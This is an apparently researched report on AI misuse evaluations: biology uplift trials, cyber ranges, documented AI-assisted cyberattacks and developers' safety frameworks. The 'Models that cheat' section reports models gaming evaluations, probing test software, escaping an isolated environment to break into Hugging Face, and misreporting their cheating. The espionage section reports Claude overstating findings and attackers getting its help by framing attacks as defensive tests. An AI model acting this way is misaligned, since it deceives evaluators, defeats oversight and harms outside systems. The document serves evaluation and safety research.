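Trained scientists gain five times as many points from the model as specialists do. They know enough to use its advice and still have a lot to learn from it. An evaluator who tested only specialists would find an uplift of 5 points and might conclude that the model hardly matters. Testing only novices would also miss the scientists' larger gain, because novices' absolute uplift is less than half as large. Measured as a ratio, uplift is highest for novices and second highest for scientists.

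The total gain also depends on how many people are in each group. If 100 novices, 20 scientists and five specialists made an attempt, the model would add ten successes among the novices, five among the scientists and about 0.25 among the specialists.

A strong stand-in can still provide a rough limit. Write S₁ for the chance of success with the model and S₀ for the chance without it. If the stand-in *p* is at least as strong as the attacker *a*, then S₁(p) ≥ S₁(a), so

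uplift for *a* = S₁(a) − S₀(a) ≤ S₁(p) − S₀(a)

In the table, specialists succeed 65% of the time with the model and scientists 25% of the time without it, so the scientists' uplift can't exceed 40 points. That limit isn't very informative, but it becomes useful when the strong stand-in does badly. If specialists with the model succeeded only 3% of the time, no weaker group could gain more than 3 points.

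### Written plans and computer tasks

In the early trials, participants wrote plans, which experts then scored. One was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND. Its 36 participants, a mix of experts and novices, planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. Compared with the internet alone, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

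OpenAI avoided that problem in its own 2024 trial by providing a research version of GPT-4 with weaker restrictions. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by only 0.25, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

Later trials by AI companies found larger gains. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists one trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The gain was large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

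Anthropic ran two more biology trials on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's safety document, people who wrote virology protocols with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. One critical error can be enough to ruin an experiment, so even a much better protocol may still fail.

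The largest reported effect comes from computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and exercises, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models beat experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

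*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to 17% with one, so they were still usually wrong. The ratio of these rounded rates is 3.4, so the published 4.16 may be an odds ratio or come from a statistical adjustment. The sample was also less varied than the number of answers suggests. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, alternating between having a model and not having one, while the other 47 participants usually did one programming task each.

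### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran before the results of the Cambridge trial came out. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Biologists also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what novices could do alone. The staff's observations are more useful than the completion rates. For example, they saw an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly give instructions to press a red button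 on machines that had none.

The Cambridge trial was large enough to compare people with and without models. Its main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The relative uplift, the ratio of these rates, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7.

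*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that trials should be able to detect a fivefold uplift and should report the effect sizes they rule out, rather than just "no significant difference". By that standard the Cambridge result is informative, because a fivefold uplift would have meant a success rate of about 33% in the group with models. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". But the result doesn't rule out a twofold uplift. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group to succeed. With the much lower rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

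Most forecasters had expected the models to help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Thirty of them were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Success with the internet only | Success with models |
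|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. A statistical model that was fitted after the trial and pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

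### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the confidence intervals for the computer tasks and the main laboratory outcome don't overlap. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a written test gives credit for each right answer, while the main laboratory outcome gave none for completing two of the three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory work into 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models completed 21 of them. Scored this way, the laboratory results look more like the written ones, though the gains are still modest.

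The usual explanation is *tacit skill*, the practical know-how that people get from doing something or watching it done. This has some support, since both groups in Cambridge rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

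But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. More than half of the control group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. It was also the task in which models helped most clearly. The models did worse at a part of the DNA task that people could have done entirely on a computer.

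*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of that task published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, suggests that bad advice from the models accounts for a good part of the failure. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%). The 41% could be too high for the group as a whole, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

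Time can't easily explain the difference either. The laboratory volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions, far more time than anyone spent on a computer task. They might have needed even longer, but extra time would have helped the control group too. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of finishing each week without a model and a 1.5% chance with one. After eight weeks, 7.7% and 11.4% would have finished, a gap of 3.7 points. The gap would grow to 9.5 points after 26 weeks, but fall to 3.8 after 300 weeks because nearly everyone in both groups would have finished. An eight-week trial would therefore understate the absolute uplift for an attacker who plans for six months, but not necessarily for one with no deadline.

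Many volunteers also used the models poorly. In Cambridge, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Yet volunteers who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, perhaps because the novices did not know what to ask or which answers to distrust.

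A user with more training could do better. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the scoring criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A trained scientist is more likely than a novice to supply such a hint, so the middle row of the invented table may be realistic. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested this.

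Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used models from roughly the same period, so the age of the models doesn't explain the gap. But it does limit how well both studies' results apply to current models. Four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers and handle badly written questions much better.

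### How volunteers differ from attackers

When few people succeed, anything that raises everyone's chances tends to raise the absolute uplift too. Suppose extra effort doubled both success rates for the novices in the table, from 5% to 10% without the model and from 15% to 30% with it. Their absolute uplift would double from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the ratio would stay at three. Specialists already succeed most of the time, so extra effort would leave less room for the model to improve their chances.

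Volunteers' weaker motivation probably makes trials underestimate the absolute uplift for novices. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. The Cambridge volunteers received a bonus for completing the protocol, but few can have cared about the result as much as a committed terrorist would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

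*Persistence* has an effect in the same direction. In Cambridge, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among those who stayed, 79.7% of the people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others. This 17-point gap was statistically significant, unlike the 13.5-point gap in the main analysis. However, the people who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

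*Selection* could make the estimate too high or too low. The Cambridge volunteers were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Some people who seriously attempt a biological attack will have chosen it because they have training. Their uplift may be larger than a novice's in absolute terms but smaller in relative terms. Other attackers may be less capable than these students and gain almost nothing. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organizations or social media.

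*Teams* could also gain either more or less from a model than people working alone. The Cambridge volunteers worked alone, and the organizers blocked email and messaging. A group of attackers could have its best AI user handle the model and its most skilled lab worker do the laboratory work, which would increase the uplift. But a group that already includes a biologist has less need of a model. A real attacker without AI could also ask a knowledgeable friend for help, which the control group couldn't do, so the trial may overstate what the model adds.

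*Fear of detection* mostly makes trials overestimate the gain. The volunteers had a stocked laboratory and models without safety classifiers, and they had nothing to hide. An attacker has to obtain equipment without attracting attention, and may fail at that stage with or without a model. An attacker who worries that an AI company is reading the conversation may also ask fewer or vaguer questions. But a model that runs on the attacker's own computer is safer to consult than a human expert who might call the police.

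The control group had no AI, whereas a real attacker can already download an open-weight model. The trial therefore measures how much AI in general helps people who already have internet access. The uplift from releasing one more model is probably smaller, unless that model can do something that the available ones cannot.

Together, these differences don't imply a clear correction to the trials' results. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the Cambridge trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

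### Keeping up with new models

A developer can't run an eight-week trial before every release. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. Like other repeated testing, this schedule doesn't suit models with published weights.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests filling the gaps with a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Fitting such a model requires results from several comparable trials, but so far there is only one large laboratory trial. It mainly showed that high benchmark scores had led most people to expect too much uplift.

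The trial's results slightly lowered forecasters' estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% before they knew the results and 0.2% afterward. It would be 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them. The forecasters expected only 7% of the people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

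Anthropic is already more cautious than that forecast. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether the models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Trials with experts would help answer that question, but METR expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are hard to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

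## When do tests overstate the danger, and what do recorded attacks show?

The Cambridge laboratory trial found less uplift than most forecasters expected. Hacking tests can exaggerate the danger too, if they are easier than a real attack or measure a skill attackers don't need. One check is to compare the tests with recorded attacks. By late 2026, AI companies, security firms and governments had described intrusions in which AI did much of the work.

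### Networks without defenders

AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges. It said its ranges were easier than real networks in several ways. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

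The risk of getting caught matters more in a long attack. Suppose a model always completes the 32 steps of The Last Ones when the range is undefended. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of detecting and removing it at each step, it would finish 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attempts. If the chance were 1% per step, it would finish about 72%. A perfect score on the undefended range is consistent with either result.

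But detection helps only if defenders act in time. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers at an internet provider planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google found AI attack tools favor speed over stealth and succeed despite leaving obvious traces. An undefended range therefore exaggerates the danger most for organizations that respond quickly.

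Simple hacking puzzles leave out even more. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about why AISI began building ranges, Ghanem (2025) describes puzzles in which every machine is visible to every other and there are few false trails. Someone attacking a real company has to do a lot of tedious exploration without getting caught. Ghanem said he would probably want to check the ability to avoid monitoring first.

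RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Some tests already include defenses, and models still make progress. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier systems completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks and could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defenses. AISI also ran several models against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defenses as the live version, and every model found flaws worth fixing.

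### Planted flaws and helpful hints

AISI explains that the experts who build its ranges arrange the flaws into a chain that starts inside the network. A model's failure on such a range can't be due to the lack of a route, because one exists. A real network may have no such route. A planted route removes an obstacle, as a leg-up does in a test of a bank, so success on the range doesn't show how often a real attack would work. Zero Energy avoids this problem because it has no planted route.

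Evaluators can also give the model part of the answer. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack. In some of AISI's exploratory tests, according to Ghanem, a person suggests what the model should try next. Such tests show how close the model is to a solution, but not what it would do alone. Several well-known benchmarks describe the flaw that the model has to exploit, and one of them, ExploitGym, also switches off standard security protections. Describing the flaw is realistic for attackers who exploit published flaws, but not for those who have to find their own.

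A model can also benefit from another attacker's work. RAND saw one model build on the progress of a different model, which saved it time and money. Criminals could do the same on a network whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. In a test, the first model's progress would inflate the second model's score if the evaluators forgot to reset the network.

Adjusting test results for the help a model received can lead evaluators to understate the danger. In April, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) noted that Mythos Preview had often stalled in more complex environments and needed prompting, and took this as a sign that expert users still mattered. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed the industrial range where the earlier one had stalled.

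### Skills that attackers were not short of

A realistic test can still exaggerate the danger if the task it measures was never an obstacle for attackers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a capability score is only part of a risk assessment, which must also consider how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow.

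Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they accept that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the technology. They also cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case the studies tested the wrong skill.

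A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a bottleneck matters. If a task takes up a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If writing emails is 5% of a scammer's work, an AI that wrote them instantly would speed up the operation by only about 5%. If AI could do 85% of the work instantly, the operation would run almost seven times as fast.

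Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models on 100 everyday technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, with accuracy ranging from 33% to 55%. Despite these scores, the paper rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and was useful mainly to people who already had technical knowledge. It warned that automating the work that follows a break-in would be more serious because it would save far more labor.

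One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which skills will matter, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They point to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a computer. Thousands of papers cite the early work on these, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematically optimized kind to cause harm. People who try to fool cameras usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

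### Models that cheat

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

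AISI can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When it asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has another AI model read the full record of each run and flag suspicious actions. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. Staff also review transcripts for every capability result that AISI publishes. AISI believes that no cheating has inflated those results, but reviewers can't know how many cases they missed. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

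Suppose 12 of 20 runs appear to succeed, but the model cheated in four of those 12. The reported success rate would be 60% instead of 40%. If reviewers caught three of the four cheats, it would be 45%. Even 40% could be too low, because the model might have solved some of those four tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the test is therefore better than just subtracting the runs where the model cheated.

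Cheating can also reveal a capability that the test was not measuring, as it did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. According to CSIS, models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores would have overstated how well they could do the exercise. But Hugging Face's systems were real, and no evaluator had planted a vulnerability in them, so the break-in is stronger evidence of hacking ability than most test scores. It doesn't show how much a criminal could have done with the same models, because no criminal was directing them or had to get past the safeguards on a public version.

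### How large a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and skeptics called this hype. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about finding flaws and a different one about exploiting them.

Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real. Epoch AI estimates that it was seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The small difference some skeptics saw between the two models is weak evidence against the jump, because some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the models.

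The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations, including partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the new model. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, the count could have risen this much even if the new model found no more flaws per dollar than the old ones.

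The developers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws in it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Other partners were more impressed, and Mozilla compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These improvements could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever the AI reports.

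### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the best-known AI-run attack in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

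Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets, got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests, and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. If Claude's share of the work equals the share of human labor hours it saved, Amdahl's law implies that the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many attacks.

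The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Earlier tests had not clearly pointed to an attack like this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. In February 2025, Ghanem said that attackers using AI agents were rare in the real world, if they existed at all.

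The tests did not overstate the danger in this case, and may well have understated it. The models in AISI's range worked alone on one fixed network, while Claude had people guiding it and many networks to try. Even a 10% chance against each of 30 targets would give the group three successes on average.

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. CyberScoop reported that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont called all the techniques "off-the-shelf" and criticized the report for including no *indicators of compromise*, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also noted the missing traces. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card dismissed the disclosure as "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack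 paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

Anthropic said that the group relied mostly on ordinary tools and that the new development was an AI model running them, so the criticism that the techniques were off-the-shelf doesn't undermine its main claim. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure or the attribution to China.

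### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) answers part of that criticism by giving indicators of compromise for several cases. The table summarizes five of them.

| Attackers | What the AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Ran phishing operations, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Targeted more than 20 organizations and stole data from several |
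| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Took login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organizations, with a few known break-ins |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and extracted data | Took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
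| Russian-speaking criminal | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in four days | Stole one vendor's access keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but these cases go beyond the moderate risk that Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw in chat assistants. AI agents did the work that follows a break-in, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned they might, and one hacktivist could run a campaign that Anthropic thinks would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

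The cases also make AISI's ranges look more realistic in assuming that the attacker is already inside the network. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and attackers who have those don't need the AI to break in.

But most attackers used AI for something else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine percent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is a large part of what the ranges test. Success on a range is therefore weak evidence of how useful a model was to the typical attacker in this group. It is more relevant to the most dangerous attackers, since the accounts that used Claude to move between machines had unusually high scores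 on Anthropic's risk scale.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase. The scale also measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

Other organizations have begun to report cases too:

- Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
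- India's cyber emergency agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorized payments, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports.
- The security firm TrendAI has analyzed three campaigns. One used a tool with 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

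These reports make it much harder to dismiss AI-run attacks as one company's marketing, but they don't establish how often such attacks succeed. The five Swiss cases are probably not a random sample, because organizations are more likely to notice and investigate attacks that succeeded. Even if they were, four successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%.

### Why the record is a weak check

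The record contains only attacks that somebody detected and chose to describe, so it has the same selection effects as other threat intelligence. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Much of the detail comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. These companies can see what their own model did, but often not what happened on the victim's network or what the attackers did with other tools. They can't see an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer at all.

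Detection also changes the outcome of an attack. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over about ten days, as it found them. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into if it had kept its access.

The attackers also used older or weaker models than the ones that now cause the most concern. All the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. This may mean that the safeguards on the stronger models work, that few attackers had access to those models, or that Anthropic missed some attacks. If there were ten independent attacks and Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each one, it would miss all ten about 11% of the time. Evaluators can therefore use the recorded attacks to check their claims about earlier models, but not yet their claims about the newest ones.

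It is also unclear what the attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and some of its affiliates' victims might have lost their data anyway.

### What a fair comparison would need

To calculate a success rate, researchers need to know about failed attacks as well as successful ones. AI companies could publish how many hacking campaigns they detected with each model, how many got into a network, and how many they interrupted. It would also help to know how much computation the attackers used in each campaign, how often a person stepped in, where the attack stalled, and what defenses the victim had. CSIS recommends that government agencies require incident reporting and audit logs for the frontier systems they buy. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators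 to compare AI with the tools attackers already have, and to include costs.

Evaluators could then rebuild a victim's network, with its defenses, and run the same version of the model with the same budget. They should record their forecast before learning how the real attack went. The Hugging Face incident may be a good place to start, because OpenAI could have records of what its models did, and Hugging Face has reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events from its side. Repeating the attack with and without the model would also let evaluators estimate uplift.

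Researchers could estimate the number of undetected attacks by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they count animals. If an AI company knows of *n₁* attacks, a government knows of *n₂*, and *m* attacks are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

With 40 attacks on the company's list, 30 on the government's and 12 on both, the estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 58 different attacks, so about 42 would be on neither. The method assumes the lists are independent, but Anthropic shares its cases with the authorities. If sharing raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60, and only ten attacks would seem to be missing. To avoid this error, each organization would have to record which cases it found by itself. Even then, the estimate would leave out attacks that neither could have detected, such as one where the attacker used an open-weight model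 and the victim never noticed.

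## What do laboratories and regulators require of the stand-in?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how strong a stand-in to use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes how the company tests for severe risks and responds to them. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. None of these documents specifies an attacker as fully as the design basis threat does for American nuclear plants.

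Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that has not reached any of its listed danger levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. If the testers standing in for adversaries were too weak to notice that a model had reached one of these levels, the company could release it without the extra protections.

### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, describes the attackers it has in mind in unusual detail. One danger level concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a well-resourced team trying to develop a new one, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic wants teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors",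 which suggests that the stand-in should be representative. But Anthropic doesn't say how its testers should match such a team, and explains that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about its evaluations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from a year earlier, set a clearer standard for testers. They had to show that they could not get dangerous results from a model, using enough resources for that failure to support conclusions about realistic attackers. They also had to test models without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting. The current rules for Anthropic's Risk Reports, its regular public assessments, call for evaluation results but don't repeat that standard. Anthropic may still follow it in practice.

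OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to requiring a bounding adversary. Its tests should approximate the full capability that the attacker in the threat model could elicit, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best harness available. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version because it considered the original framework outdated for models that can hack on their own.

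Google DeepMind promises to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", chosen to suit each threat. It names "low to medium resourced actors" for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but no particular attacker for hacking. It says its evaluations must be conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than it puts into testing for them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does itself, so the company can act as the bounding adversary and use its own progress as evidence of what the model can do.

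The EU Code, published in July 2025, has the most direct rule. Developers who sign it must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk scenario, and must leave a safety margin in case their tests fail to bring out the model's full capabilities. They still have to work out who those attackers are. Following the Code may not reduce risks enough. METR (2025) based a template framework mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

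The second public draft of NIST's voluntary guidance on misuse risk, from January 2025, advises developers to write threat profiles describing who might misuse a model and how. It does not require either kind of stand-in, and it sets no fixed test budget or expiry date.

The table compares the other four documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | July 2025 |
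| Kind of stand-in | Realistic attackers, but no rule for testers | Close to bounding | Unspecified, but "conservative" | At least equal to the relevant attackers |
| Threat actor | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | In biology, novices (High) and experts (Critical) | Low to medium resources for weapons; none named for hacking | Developer decides |
| Test budget | No figure | No figure | "Appropriate" | No figure |
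| Safety margin | No figure | No figure | Warning level set slightly below the danger level | Required, but developer decides the size |
| When a result expires | New Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, sooner for a much more capable model | When the model or its deployment changes significantly | When capabilities increase materially | Review at least every 6 months for the most capable models |

None of the four specifies a number of hours, people or tokens, so two companies that follow the same rule could use very different stand-ins and both call their tests adequate.

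### Margins and deadlines

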